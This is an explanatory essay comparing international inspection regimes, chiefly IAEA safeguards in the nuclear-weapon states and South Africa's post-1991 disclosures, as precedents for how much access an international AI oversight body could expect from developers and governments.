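# Voluntary access in international inspection regimes as a precedent for AI oversight

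## Inspection rights and the question for AI oversight

In an international inspection, people who answer to an outside authority, usually an international organisation, check a country's conduct. Inspectors weigh uranium at fuel plants, take samples in chemical factories, and walk through hospitals and markets after a new disease appears. Some have a treaty right to enter, while others see only what the host government agrees to show.

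Governments are now discussing international oversight of advanced AI. A few companies, nearly all in the United States and China, build the most capable systems, and no worldwide body has a right to inspect them. Older inspection regimes, especially those in which inspectors depended on the host's goodwill, are the nearest thing to evidence of what such a body could expect to learn.

### Why consent comes first

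A state has authority over its own territory, and foreign officials have none there without its permission. An international organisation is in the same position, since it has only the powers its members gave it. (The UN Security Council can order a country to admit inspectors, as it ordered Iraq in 1991, but that power also comes from a treaty, the UN Charter, which every member has accepted.)

A government can give its permission once, in a treaty, or separately for each visit. A treaty can create compulsory access, meaning that inspectors have a standing right to enter a site and the state may not lawfully refuse them. The best-known example is the safeguards system of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which uses accounting, inspection and surveillance of nuclear material to detect its diversion to weapons. The 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty requires every member without nuclear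 weapons to accept safeguards on all its nuclear material. By March 2022, 178 states had an agreement to do so, according to the Arms Control Association, a research group in Washington. Even decades after signing, these states cannot lawfully turn inspectors away from a declared reactor.

Voluntary access depends on the host's consent to the visit, to the site or to continuing the arrangement. For example, when World Health Organization (WHO) teams investigate an outbreak, the government invites them, negotiates the programme and can end it.

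Compulsory and voluntary access can coexist in one country. Since 1997 the IAEA has offered states an additional protocol to their safeguards agreements. The protocol widens reporting and, in its full form, gives inspectors access to more places, including undeclared ones. The Non-Proliferation Treaty does not require states to adopt it. The Arms Control Association counted 138 countries with a protocol in force in December 2021, well below the number with safeguards agreements. A state without one may have to give the IAEA regular access to a reactor hall but much less access to the workshop next door.

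A treaty right to inspect does not come with the means to enforce it. Wasil (2024), in *Do We Want an "IAEA for AI"?*, points out that the IAEA can inspect, weigh evidence and report a country to the Security Council, but cannot punish it. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention, can suspend a member's privileges but otherwise relies on the Council and on individual states. Any permanent member of the Council can veto action.

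States consent to inspection more readily when they get something in return. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk and watched every truck that left the gate, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, describes this arrangement and reports a count of 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 arms control treaties from 1959 to 2015. In treaties between two states, the parties inspected each other 95% of the time. Treaties among many states used an institution's inspectors 47% of the time, roughly ten times the bilateral rate. The sample is small, but the gap is easy to explain. Hundreds of states cannot all inspect one another, and a finding from a neutral secretariat (an international body's permanent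 staff) is harder to dismiss as a rival's accusation.

### A ladder of access

Inspection regimes differ in how much has to happen before an inspector can enter a site. The table orders them from the weakest inspection rights to the strongest.

| Rung | What the outside body may do | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Published information only | Read what others have made public | The UN's scientific panel on AI |
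| Declarations | Receive the host's own account, with no right to check it on site | Yearly returns under the Biological Weapons Convention |
| Visits by invitation | Enter when and where the host agrees | WHO outbreak teams; South Africa and Iran, where they went beyond their legal duty; the biological sites that Russia, Britain and the United States opened to one another; most outside testing of AI models |
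| Selection from the host's list | Choose among facilities that the host has put forward | The IAEA in the five recognised nuclear-weapon states |
| Inspection at another state's request | Enter any site in a member state once another member asks | The challenge inspection of the Chemical Weapons Convention |
| Routine compulsory inspection | Visit regularly, with no invitation and no accusation | The IAEA in states without nuclear weapons; the OPCW at declared chemical sites |

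Syria fits more than one category of access. Joining the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 obliged it to give the OPCW access, but inspectors learned much of what they did there through negotiation.

The order reflects how little a visit depends on anyone's further decision, not how much the inspector sees. A challenge inspection, made at short notice, can reach any place in the country, while a routine inspection usually goes to places the state has declared. The challenge inspection ranks lower because a government must first be willing to accuse another, and Andersson Sundén and colleagues observe that states tend not to do this when the suspect has a great power as its patron. Even an invitation can give inspectors more access than a routine inspection if the host wants badly enough to be believed.

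The five nuclear-weapon states show why the law alone does not determine which rung a regime belongs on. Each has signed a voluntary offer agreement, under which it lists civil facilities and the IAEA chooses which to inspect. Once the agreement is in force, the state has binding obligations at the chosen facilities, but the treaty did not require the state to make the offer, and the state decided which facilities to list.

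### What inspectors check, and what they cannot see

Most inspections start from a declaration, in which a state or company reports what it holds or does. Inspectors may then check that declaration. For instance, a country entering comprehensive safeguards sends the IAEA an initial report on the type and quantity of its nuclear material.

Inspectors can question a declaration's correctness, meaning whether what the state declared is true, and its completeness, meaning whether the state left anything out. Suppose a government declares ten kilograms of plutonium in one store. An inspector with a scale and a detector can establish that the ten kilograms are there, but could spend a year in that store without learning anything about a second, undeclared one elsewhere in the country.

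Before 1991, the IAEA inspected only the facilities and materials that each state had declared. Iraq, a member of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, exploited this gap by running a secret weapons programme outside them. The Arms Control Association traces the later strengthening of safeguards, including the additional protocol, to the shock of discovering that programme and a similar one in North Korea.

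Few of the remedies involved closer inspection of declared sites. Inspectors began to take environmental samples, which can pick up traces of unreported work. States with an additional protocol report their trade in sensitive nuclear equipment, so an exporter's records can reveal a shipment missing from the importer's. They also declare research that involves no nuclear material. From this evidence the IAEA can draw what it calls a broader conclusion, that a state's declaration is correct and complete, but it has to renew that judgement every year. As of June 2017, it had drawn one for 69 states. Even for states that had accepted the fullest inspection available, the agency had to infer completeness from many sources and might not be able to reach the same conclusion the next year.

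Managed access means rules that let the host protect secrets while inspectors are on site. A chemical company, for example, may cover a control panel or admit the team to only some rooms. This makes it easier for a host to consent to an inspection, but it also means that inspectors may enter a building without seeing everything in it.

National technical means are a state's own sources of information about others, such as satellites and intercepted signals. The United States and the Soviet Union used satellites to count each other's missile silos, which required no invitation, and wrote the practice into their treaties. Andersson Sundén and colleagues found ten clauses that forbid interference with such monitoring and seven that forbid concealment from it, all in bilateral agreements. These sources mainly help check whether a declaration is complete, since they can point to sites it omits.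 But they belong to governments, and an international secretariat gets only what those governments choose to share.

### Rights on paper and access on the ground

Much confusion about inspection comes from failing to distinguish between rights that exist in law, rights that are used, and the access inspectors obtain in practice. The challenge inspection is a right in law, but no state has ever requested one, so it has produced no findings, though it may still deter violations. The IAEA constantly uses its right to routine inspections, carrying out about 3,000 verification activities a year at more than 1,300 facilities.

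A regime's treaty text is a poor guide to what its inspectors know, because the access they get can fall short of their legal rights or exceed them. An inspector with the right to enter a plant may still need a visa to enter the country, for example, and governments had caused enough trouble over visas that the additional protocol requires them to issue inspectors multiple-entry visas, valid for at least a year, within a month. South Africa, by contrast, let the IAEA go further than its safeguards agreement required.

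### What the existing AI bodies may do

The international arrangements for AI stand near the bottom of the ladder, because none of their founding texts gives anyone a right to enter a site or demand data.

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. Under the Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025), the panel's 40 members serve in a personal capacity for three years and write assessments "synthesizing and analysing existing research". They must give the Assembly one summary report a year, which may not prescribe policy, and can add shorter briefs on particular themes. They may form working groups and consult outside experts informally. The resolution does not empower the panel to call for documents, visit a laboratory or require an answer from a company or a government, and it excludes military AI. The panel's first comprehensive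 report is due in 2027, according to the United Nations (2026).

In a preliminary report in July, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) wrote that some disclosures are compulsory by law but that government experts "primarily receive the testing data that developers choose to share". It added that without independent assessment of the kind that exists for medicines and aircraft, assurance of safety "largely depends on developer goodwill". This passage concerns national governments, some of which have technical staff and working relations with the companies. The panel, whose mandate is to synthesise existing research, is further removed from the testing data than those governments are.

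Nine countries and the European Commission launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco in November 2024 to link the government offices that test advanced AI models. The network's *Mission statement* (2024) describes the members as technical organisations and the network as a means of cooperation between them. It creates no inspectorate and gives the network no right to any developer's data. In December 2025 the members renamed the network the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator. The UK government's announcement, *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, emphasises methods of measurement. A member may have powers at home. The European Commission, for example, can require documents and access to models under the EU's AI Act, but the network does not acquire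 those powers.

The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which President Emmanuel Macron of France hosted on 9 November 2026, differs from both in that AI companies signed it. In the text on the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), developers commit to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks, which amounts to promising declarations. They also commit to support evaluation by qualified independent evaluators, but only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". The call does not specify who decides what is appropriate. Elsewhere, the signatories accept the oversight of national authorities and "credible, competent and independent third-party evaluation". This wording is firmer, but it names no evaluator and grants no right of entry.

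Published versions of the Paris Call differ in how they treat verification. The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) and the Dutch version list it among the matters on which results are urgent. The same sentence in the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) omits the word.

Six states and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, were on the first list of signatories. Two weeks later Macron put the total at 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, reported on 10 November that the United States, China, Google and Meta had not signed, and that a French safety group, CeSIA, thought the declaration was too weak. These absences matter more for access than the signatures do, because an inspectorate would need the consent of the US and Chinese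 governments before anyone else's. By the UN panel's figures, the two countries held 90% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters in 2025. Washington had been moving toward self-regulation, which was the main subject of an agreement that several chief executives signed at President Donald Trump's invitation in September, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026).

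Proposals for an "IAEA for AI" would go much further than any of this, and the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, has moved some way toward them. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that at a summit in Barbados on 23 November he urged member states to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year and to back it with independent, credible oversight. The elements he listed include common approaches to testing, basic transparency requirements and independent evaluation of advanced models, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports that he told the Security Council the next day that countries should agree on common methods to evaluate and verify risks. "Independent evaluation" could mean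 running tests on whatever model a developer submits, or it could also include a right to choose the model, see the records behind it and come back unannounced. Guterres, who leaves office at the end of December, left that choice to the states that would negotiate the framework.

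## Nuclear-weapon states: inspection of the sites they offer

The five recognised nuclear-weapon states, the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France, already admit international inspectors to some of their nuclear sites. They include the two countries whose consent an AI inspectorate would need before anyone else's, the United States and China. The Non-Proliferation Treaty doesn't require any of the five to accept safeguards, and they do so under voluntary offer agreements. In 2024 the International Atomic Energy Agency had ten facilities under safeguards in the five countries combined, while its inspectors worked at more than 1,300 sites worldwide.

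The number is that small mostly because the governments that had wanted the offers also agreed that the IAEA should use them sparingly, not because of obstruction.

### A promise to commercial rivals

The Bureau of International Security and Nonproliferation's *Agreement Between The United States of America and The International Atomic Energy*, a State Department history, traces the American offer to the treaty negotiations of 1967. Japan and the European Community members without nuclear weapons objected to a draft that would put inspectors in their civil plants and none in American ones. They expected inspections to interfere with production and worried that IAEA staff with access to plants and records would learn trade secrets. American companies selling the same reactors and fuel would face neither problem.

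By the end of the year the dispute had become a serious obstacle to the treaty. On 2 December President Lyndon Johnson promised to let the IAEA apply safeguards to all American nuclear activities, "excluding only those with direct national security significance". Britain made a similar offer two days later. The other three states eventually made offers too, though some were narrower. According to the French nuclear safety institute IRSN, France chooses, under the agreement it signed in 1978, which material it submits to safeguards and the installations, or parts of them, where the IAEA may check it.

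The Bureau of International Security and Nonproliferation credits the American and British offers with winning over the main industrial countries, and notes that West Germany and Japan publicly stressed the offers' importance. The Bureau is an interested party, but the sequence of events is consistent with its account. West Germany ratified the treaty in 1975 and Japan in 1976, while the IAEA did not choose its first American plants under the offer until early 1981. The American offer therefore had most of its diplomatic effect before any inspections under it began.

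In 1970 and 1971, nearly fifty governments negotiated the terms of the new safeguards agreements in an IAEA committee. They realised that the United States and Britain had as many eligible facilities as all the states without nuclear weapons combined. Inspecting all of those in the two countries would have doubled the safeguards budget. Australia proposed that the agency fully inspect only the American and British plants that were of advanced design or sensitive in international competition, and apply lesser measures at the rest. Italy, Japan and West Germany, the countries with the original grievance, endorsed the idea. They were content with full inspection of only the plants that competed most directly with their own.

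Australia and others also wanted every eligible plant to carry some of the burden, for instance by keeping records for the IAEA and sending it accounting reports. This time the agency resisted, fearing that the paperwork would overwhelm its staff. As a compromise, a protocol to the American agreement lets the IAEA decide which plants, if any, should report without routine inspection.

### The American agreement, step by step

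The agreement took effect on 9 December 1980. It opens all American nuclear facilities to safeguards except those associated with activities of direct national security significance, and the United States alone decides which facilities are exempt.

Everything else goes on a list of eligible facilities. For a commercial plant, the process starts when a company applies for a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the civil nuclear regulator. According to the NRC's *Implementing IAEA Safeguards*, the commission then nominates the plant for the list, and federal agencies assess whether it has national security significance. If it has none, the State Department submits the updated list to Congress and then, if Congress does not object, to the IAEA.

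Only the IAEA may choose sites from the US list, although it must take account of the US government's duty not to burden one company while sparing a similar competitor. Before selecting a plant, the agency discusses it with the US government and usually sees some preliminary information to judge whether inspections there would serve its purpose. It tends to pick plants involved in international trade, or plants where its staff can learn something useful for their work in other countries. Sometimes the US government asks for safeguards at a particular site to advance its own non-proliferation aims.

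After the IAEA selects a plant, the US government has 45 days to supply design information. The company fills in a questionnaire describing the plant and the flow of nuclear material through it, leaving out classified information. Federal agencies decide case by case how to pass on trade secrets that the IAEA needs. If a document is especially sensitive, the United States can ask the inspectors to study it on American premises rather than in Vienna. The government must also report the plant's initial inventory of nuclear material within 30 days of the end of the month in which the IAEA selected the plant.

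Inspectors may visit the building to check the answers in the questionnaire. The agency then proposes where and how it will take measurements and install equipment, and negotiates the details with the government and the operator. The procedures must match those at similar plants in states without nuclear weapons, because unequal treatment was the original complaint. Inspections begin under temporary arrangements and continue under a permanent document called a facility attachment. From then on, routine inspectors have access only to the plant's records and to agreed "strategic points" where they can follow the material.

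The United States can object to any inspector the IAEA proposes. The agency normally announces each visit in advance, an NRC employee attends, and the company provides escorts. At an opening meeting, the inspectors explain what they want to do. They may examine records, check the operator's instruments, make their own measurements and take samples for laboratory analysis. The NRC's *IAEA Safeguards* says the government may shield any activity, component or process it considers sensitive, but the company must then make a reasonable effort to provide the necessary data by other means. This is called managed access, and plants in states without nuclear weapons can ask for similar protection.

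Those plants have no right to withdraw from inspection. The United States, by contrast, may take nuclear material out of a safeguarded facility and use it for any purpose, including weapons, as long as it notifies the IAEA beforehand. It may also remove the facility from the list. If the IAEA has selected the site, the government must give advance notice and state the amount and composition of the material there, but in "exceptional circumstances" it can remove the site without advance notice.

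The obligations are binding between a site's selection and its removal, but the IAEA's last resort against a breach would be the Security Council, where the United States has a veto.

The agency's early selections closely followed the Australian plan. It started in 1981 with two commercial reactors and a fuel fabrication plant, and until 1988 it replaced them with others about every two years. By the end of 1984 it had selected every American plant that made fuel for commercial power reactors, either for inspection or for reporting alone. It also inspected a gas centrifuge plant in Portsmouth, Ohio, for two years. Centrifuges enrich uranium, and their design is among the industry's most closely guarded secrets, yet IAEA inspectors had the right to enter the centrifuge halls unannounced a limited number of times a year.

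The US government took Portsmouth off the list in July 1985. The Department of Energy had cancelled the centrifuge project in June and then removed the nuclear material, so there was nothing left to safeguard. On paper, the government has a broad right to remove plants, but here it was not using that right to shut inspectors out.

### Ten facilities out of hundreds

By December 2020, when the NRC last reviewed its figures, the American list had grown to nearly 300 facilities. The IAEA was inspecting one of them, the K-Area store at the Savannah River Site in South Carolina. Four commercial plants were sending accounting reports without being inspected: three fuel fabrication plants, in Washington state, South Carolina and North Carolina, and a centrifuge enrichment plant in New Mexico. The IAEA had selected about twenty American facilities for inspection since 1980. Twelve of them held NRC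 licences, but the IAEA had selected no NRC-licensed facility since 2010.

The American total has not risen since. The Hiroshima Organization for Global Peace's *Hiroshima Report 2026*, which draws on the IAEA's annual report for 2024, again lists one American facility under safeguards, a store. China had a power reactor and an enrichment plant. France had three facilities: the La Hague reprocessing plant, which extracts plutonium from used fuel; the Georges Besse enrichment plant; and a plant at Marcoule that makes fuel containing plutonium. Russia had one store, and Britain had an enrichment plant and two stores. The same IAEA report lists sixteen facilities under safeguards in India, more than in the five nuclear-weapon states combined. India never joined the treaty and has a separate agreement covering its civil facilities.

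The IAEA does not publish the number of inspections in these countries, but two of the hosts do. In France, the agency made 10 visits in 2024, which took 61 person-days. In Britain, it carried out 37 inspections that year, according to the Office for Nuclear Regulation's *Safeguards Annual Report 2024*. The regulator counts four inspected facilities on two sites, while the IAEA counts three facilities. The categories may not match exactly, but Britain and France together probably accounted for less than 2% of the IAEA's roughly 3,000 field activities worldwide.

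The IAEA selects few sites, but it can inspect them often. The *Safeguards Annual Report 2025* of the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) records 31 IAEA inspections at four British facilities in one year, or nearly eight each. The ONR carried out only 20 safeguards inspections of its own in that year, although it is responsible for the entire civil sector.

Inspectors also find things to query. The British report describes continuing work to explain differences between the records kept at sites and the accounts that the regulator sends to the IAEA. It attributes them to British rules that require data in a different form from the IAEA's, so mismatches arise when the data are converted. The finding is minor and fairly typical of material accounting, where much of the work is finding out why two sets of figures disagree.

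### Budgets, priorities and refusals

There is little sign that the United States, France or Britain is keeping the IAEA out. Such signs would include short lists of eligible sites, complaints about blocked visits, or plants removed from the list soon after the IAEA selected them. The American list grew by roughly half while the number of inspected sites fell to one. In France 17 facilities were open to IAEA inspection in 2024 and the agency chose three. The British regulator reports that the IAEA raised no significant issues about how it handled inspections in 2025.

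The Hiroshima report describes the application of safeguards in China and Russia as limited compared with the other three nuclear-weapon states. These two are harder to judge because a low number of inspected sites could mean either that the state offered few or that the agency chose few of those offered. The offers may explain at least part of the difference.

In the other three countries, the agency's own priorities explain most of it. The IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025) sets out a new method for deciding where inspectors should go. The agency estimates how long a state would need to acquire material for a weapon by each route, then concentrates on the fastest routes and the most sensitive material. It must work within its existing resources, so more visits in one place may mean fewer in another. It started with states that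 have accepted the fullest safeguards, is now adapting the method for other states without nuclear weapons, and will consider the five nuclear-weapon states only after that.

This order makes sense given the purpose of safeguards. Inspectors who spend a day at a reactor in a state without nuclear weapons might help reveal the start of a weapons programme. They could learn little of comparable importance from a day at an American reactor, because the United States already has thousands of warheads and may lawfully withdraw the reactor's fuel from safeguards.

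Within the five countries, the agency also favours sites with sensitive material. Of the ten facilities in 2024, three enriched uranium, two reprocessed plutonium or made fuel from it, and four were storage sites. Only one was a power reactor, although reactors are by far the most common large nuclear installations.

Euratom, the European Union's nuclear body, already inspects civil nuclear sites in France and has compulsory powers over all civil nuclear material there. *Safeguards in France* (Bonino and Oddou, 2019) reports that Euratom carried out 326 inspections in 2017, using about 1,399 person-days. With the IAEA's inspections included, the totals were 345 inspections and 1,521 person-days, so the IAEA supplied about 8% of the person-days. French plants are therefore among the most heavily inspected in the world, though mostly by a regional body of which France is a member. Euratom no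 longer inspects in Britain, which left Euratom when it left the European Union.

Britain still reports to the IAEA on every facility it offers for inspection, a practice the agency found too burdensome in the 1970s. The ONR's *Voluntary Offer Agreement* explains that the regulator sends accounting reports and basic design information even for facilities that no inspector visits. In 2025 it sent more than a thousand reports, with about half a million lines of data. The IAEA therefore has declarations from the whole British civil nuclear industry but checks them on site at only four facilities.

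### Five additional protocols

All five states have also adopted additional protocols, which in other countries serve largely to help the IAEA find undeclared nuclear work. The IAEA's model protocol provides for complementary access (visits to places outside routine inspections) and for wide-area environmental sampling, in which inspectors look for traces of nuclear activity across a region.

The five protocols differ greatly despite their common name. *A Comparison of the Additional Protocols of the Five Nuclear Weapon States* (Uribe, Sandoval and colleagues, 2009), written at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, goes through them article by article.

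| State | What it reports | Complementary access | Wide-area sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Everything in the IAEA's model text, subject to a national security exclusion | Yes, with the same exclusion | Yes, with the same exclusion |
| Britain | Mainly work done for or with states that have no nuclear weapons | Limited | Only to help detect undeclared work in such states |
| France | As Britain, but without material exempted from safeguards | Limited | None |
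| Russia | Mainly work with such states, without its ten-year plans for the fuel cycle | None | None |
| China | Mainly work with such states, without research that involves no nuclear material | None | None |

The American protocol, in force since January 2009, comes closest to what states without nuclear weapons accept, but it is also the only one that adds a formal national security exclusion to the full text. The United States can invoke the exclusion unilaterally, without justifying itself to the IAEA. Uribe and colleagues point out that it could in theory use the exclusion to block complementary access altogether. The protocol's usefulness to inspectors therefore depends on American restraint, as does that of the main agreement, which lets the United States remove plants.

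Russia and China left every article on complementary access out of their protocols, and this was still so in 2025, according to the Hiroshima report. An inspector who suspected unreported work at a Russian institute would have no right under the protocol to go and look. Russia told the IAEA in 1998 that it would apply the protocol to its nuclear exports to states without nuclear weapons, its cooperation with those states on the nuclear fuel cycle, and Russian material held abroad.

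Los Alamos considered much of this information redundant, because the IAEA would receive the same facts from the other country if that country had a protocol. But duplicate reports can help the IAEA find omissions, such as when Russia reports an export that the buyer has not. Russia's protocol can therefore help inspectors in other countries, which is why Russia offered it, even though it gives them almost no view of Russia itself. China's protocol is less useful even for this purpose, since it omits the clause that would let the IAEA ask China to confirm its imports.

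### Reading the yearly conclusion

Every year the IAEA publishes its conclusions about each group of states. In 2024 it drew the broader conclusion, that "all nuclear material remained in peaceful activities", for 75 countries. For another 61 with an additional protocol, it could conclude this only about declared material.

The sentence about the five nuclear-weapon states is far narrower. It covers only nuclear material "in selected facilities to which safeguards had been applied". This excludes reactors that a state did not offer and reactors that it offered but the IAEA did not select. For the United States in 2024, the sentence therefore covered only one storage facility.

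The IAEA's conclusion is that the material either stayed in peaceful use "or had been withdrawn from safeguards as provided for in the agreements". If a state gave proper notice and then moved a tonne of plutonium from an inspected store to a bomb factory, the IAEA could truthfully publish the same conclusion the next year.

In *The Safeguards Implementation Report for 2019* (2020), the IAEA based its conclusion on finding no sign of "diversion" of the safeguarded material. By 2024 it had changed the wording to no sign of "undeclared withdrawal from safeguards". The later phrase describes the check more exactly, because inspectors at these sites are looking for material that leaves without notice. The agreements define their own purpose in the same way.

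In the five nuclear-weapon states, the IAEA checks whether the declarations for selected plants are correct, but it draws no conclusion about whether the state has declared everything. For a state without nuclear weapons, the IAEA's conclusion can change with the evidence. In 2019, for example, it could no longer draw the "broader conclusion", that all nuclear material remained in peaceful activities, for one country that had previously received it. This cannot happen to the five nuclear-weapon states, because the IAEA never draws a conclusion about their nuclear programmes as a whole.

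### Plutonium reports that anyone can stop sending

Outsiders have relied on a different voluntary arrangement for a wider view. Since the late 1990s, nine countries, including all five nuclear-weapon states, have pledged to tell the IAEA each year how much civil plutonium they hold. The agency publishes the reports as INFCIRC/549, but the arrangement gives it no right to check the figures.

The International Panel on Fissile Materials' *2024 civilian plutonium and HEU declarations submitted to IAEA* puts the total reported for the end of 2024 at about 379 tonnes of material. Only about 146 tonnes were under IAEA or Euratom safeguards. The states have promised in various ways not to use the other 232 tonnes for military purposes, but no international inspector verifies this.

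Some of the American plutonium would be awkward to verify even with full cooperation. The United States declared 49.4 tonnes and described 44.8 tonnes of it as "held elsewhere". A panel of independent experts believes that most of this is still in weapon components, which a foreign inspector could hardly examine without learning about weapon design.

China's last report showed 40.9 kilograms of plutonium at the end of 2016, enough for about five bombs by the IAEA's rule of thumb of eight kilograms each. None of its next eight reports had appeared by 2 March 2026, so outsiders have no official figure for those years. The United States also filed nothing for 2023, but its next report contained enough information for the panel to put that year's total at 49 tonnes.

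Neither country was legally required to report. China's failure to report did not affect the IAEA's yearly conclusion either, because that conclusion covered only the two Chinese facilities under safeguards. The 2024 conclusion was the same for China as for the other four nuclear-weapon states.

When plutonium crosses borders, outsiders can compare the countries' reports. Japan, for instance, reports having 21.7 tonnes in Britain and 14.1 tonnes in France. Britain reports holding 24.1 tonnes of foreign plutonium and France 14.45 tonnes, so the three accounts are at least consistent. Outsiders cannot make this comparison for plutonium that China separates and keeps at home.

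There, analysts have to estimate. They use satellite photographs to judge when a reprocessing plant was finished and whether it seems to be running, and official plans or procurement notices to judge its capacity. Trade records can also show which reactors are receiving fuel. Used fuel from an ordinary power reactor is about 1% plutonium, so a plant that can treat 200 tonnes of it a year could separate up to about two tonnes of plutonium annually, nearly fifty times the last stock that China declared. But a plant can look active while standing idle for months, so this kind of estimate is an upper limit, and the true figure may be much lower.

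### Whether the offers are only symbolic

Many governments still object that states without nuclear weapons must open everything to inspection while the five nuclear-weapon states choose what to open. In a working paper for a 2025 meeting on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the non-aligned states called on the five to accept comprehensive safeguards. Some close allies of the United States have asked only for safeguards at more of the five states' civil facilities. Even Uribe and colleagues, who were sympathetic to the protocols, thought that Russia's and China's were more useful as statements of cooperation than as sources of information.

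The criticism is fair as a description of what the IAEA learns about the five nuclear-weapon states. An inspectorate that visits one American site in 300, and that the United States may ask to leave, could not detect a secret American programme. But the offers had the more modest purposes of reassuring commercial competitors and letting inspectors practise on advanced plants. They were not designed to detect secret weapons programmes, since the treaty already accepts that these states have weapons, and the agreements let them take material back for military use.

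The voluntary offers have served their second purpose well. Two years at Portsmouth gave the IAEA experience of centrifuge halls that it could use in countries where enrichment was a proliferation risk. Britain is helping to run a safeguards training centre at its enrichment site in Capenhurst. In 2021 the United States asked the agency to consider applying safeguards to plutonium bound for permanent underground disposal, and the two have since been testing cameras and unattended monitors at the site that will ship it. The plutonium is already under the voluntary offer, so it presumably comes from K-Area. Finland and Sweden are preparing underground repositories for used fuel, which the agency will also have to safeguard.

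The fairness argument is weaker than it was in the 1980s, at least in the United States. The only American site under inspection is a government store for former weapons plutonium, which has no commercial competitors. The enrichment plant in New Mexico sells in an international market, but it only submits reports and receives no routine inspections, while enrichment plants in Britain, France and China do receive inspectors. A Japanese fuel company could reasonably say that the promise of 1967 has lapsed in the country that first made it, even though it was the IAEA that decided not to inspect American commercial plants.

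The agreements would also do little to help other governments find out whether the five were producing more material for weapons. That question has become more pressing with China's rapid nuclear build-up, and China's plutonium reports, which provided one of the few relevant official figures, have lapsed.

Still, a host that wants to be believed can offer substantial access even under such a loose agreement. In 1993 President Bill Clinton announced that the United States would place nuclear material it no longer needed for defence under IAEA safeguards, which no treaty required. Inspectors gained access to bomb-grade uranium in Tennessee and plutonium in Washington state. Britain now plans to move plutonium out of its present stores at Sellafield, in north-west England, repackage or treat it, and put it in a newer store. Although the government could have let safeguards lapse when the material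 moved, it has agreed with the IAEA that the new store will come under safeguards when the treatment plant starts work in 2028, so that the same quantity of plutonium stays under inspection.

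## South Africa and Iran: access beyond the legal duty

Unlike the five nuclear-weapon states, South Africa and Iran accepted compulsory safeguards on all their nuclear material. For a time, both also gave the IAEA more access than their agreements required. South Africa did so after giving up its nuclear weapons, and inspectors reconstructed the main history of its secret weapons programme in about two years. Iran did so twice, under an additional protocol that it signed but never ratified, and withdrew the access both times. Since June 2025, Iran has also withheld much of the access it is legally required to give.

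### South Africa's late disclosure

South Africa joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in July 1991. In October it sent the IAEA its initial report, which listed a stock of highly enriched uranium, a material that can be used in nuclear weapons. South Africa did not mention that much of this uranium had recently been inside bombs. It had no duty to, because a safeguards agreement covers the nuclear material a state has, not what the state did with it before joining the treaty.

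The IAEA had just learned how much Iraq had hidden from it, and its member states asked it to check that South Africa's inventory of nuclear material was complete. Inspectors needed to know how much material the country had produced before its safeguards agreement, so South Africa gave them historical records and let them into closed plants. In September 1992 the IAEA reported that it had found no evidence that the inventory was incomplete, but warned that it could not be certain.

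On 24 March 1993 President F. W. de Klerk told parliament that South Africa had built six nuclear bombs, had started a seventh, and had dismantled them all before joining the treaty. The IAEA's earlier finding still held, since the uranium from the bombs was already part of the declared stock. But inspectors had spent more than a year checking that stock without being told that some of it came from bombs.

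South Africa went beyond what its safeguards agreement required. It gave the IAEA a standing invitation to visit any place connected with the former weapons programme, and it would consider each request to see other places.

### Reconstructing a dismantled programme

The IAEA's main concern was a pilot enrichment plant near Pretoria, which had produced the weapons uranium and closed in 1990. If the plant had made more uranium than South Africa declared, the surplus would be unaccounted for. Inspectors therefore went through the plant's operating records and estimated how much it could have made.

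They did this by drawing up a material balance. All the uranium-235 that enters an enrichment plant must end up in the enriched product, the depleted leftovers (tails), the waste or the equipment. If the records show more going in than the operator can account for, some of the product may be missing.

Small measurement errors can cause large errors in this calculation because the quantity of tails is so large. Suppose a plant has 100 tonnes of tails and the operator overestimates their uranium-235 content by 0.02 percentage points. The balance will then be wrong by 20 kilograms of uranium-235, close to the 25 kilograms that the IAEA treats as roughly enough for one bomb. The South African figures did not balance at first. After more work, the agency concluded in 1993 that the plant's probable output was consistent with the declared stock, given the uncertainty in such data.

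After de Klerk's speech, the IAEA added nuclear weapons specialists to its team. They compared records of the uranium sent to the bomb makers with records of what came back when technicians dismantled the bombs. The team concluded that all of the uranium had come back and was under safeguards.

Inspectors also interviewed people who had worked on the programme and checked their accounts against the surviving documents. They visited the buildings where the state arms company, Armscor, had made and stored the bombs, to see whether any equipment could still be used in a weapons programme. South Africa had drilled two deep shafts in the Kalahari desert for underground nuclear tests, and it filled them in under IAEA supervision in July 1993.

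The IAEA reported in September 1993 that it had found no sign that anything usable for weapons remained from the programme. The main investigation had taken nearly two years. South Africa brought an additional protocol into force in 2002, but the agency did not draw its broader conclusion about the country until about 2010.

Some uncertainty was unavoidable. South Africa had destroyed the weapon designs and many technical documents before the announcement, so inspectors could not compare the official history with a full archive. The material balance also had a margin of error, and cooperation could not improve measurements that plant operators had made carelessly ten years earlier. The IAEA's confidence came from the agreement between several kinds of evidence, including production records, the uranium itself, the buildings and the interviews, because a false account would have had to fit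 all of them.

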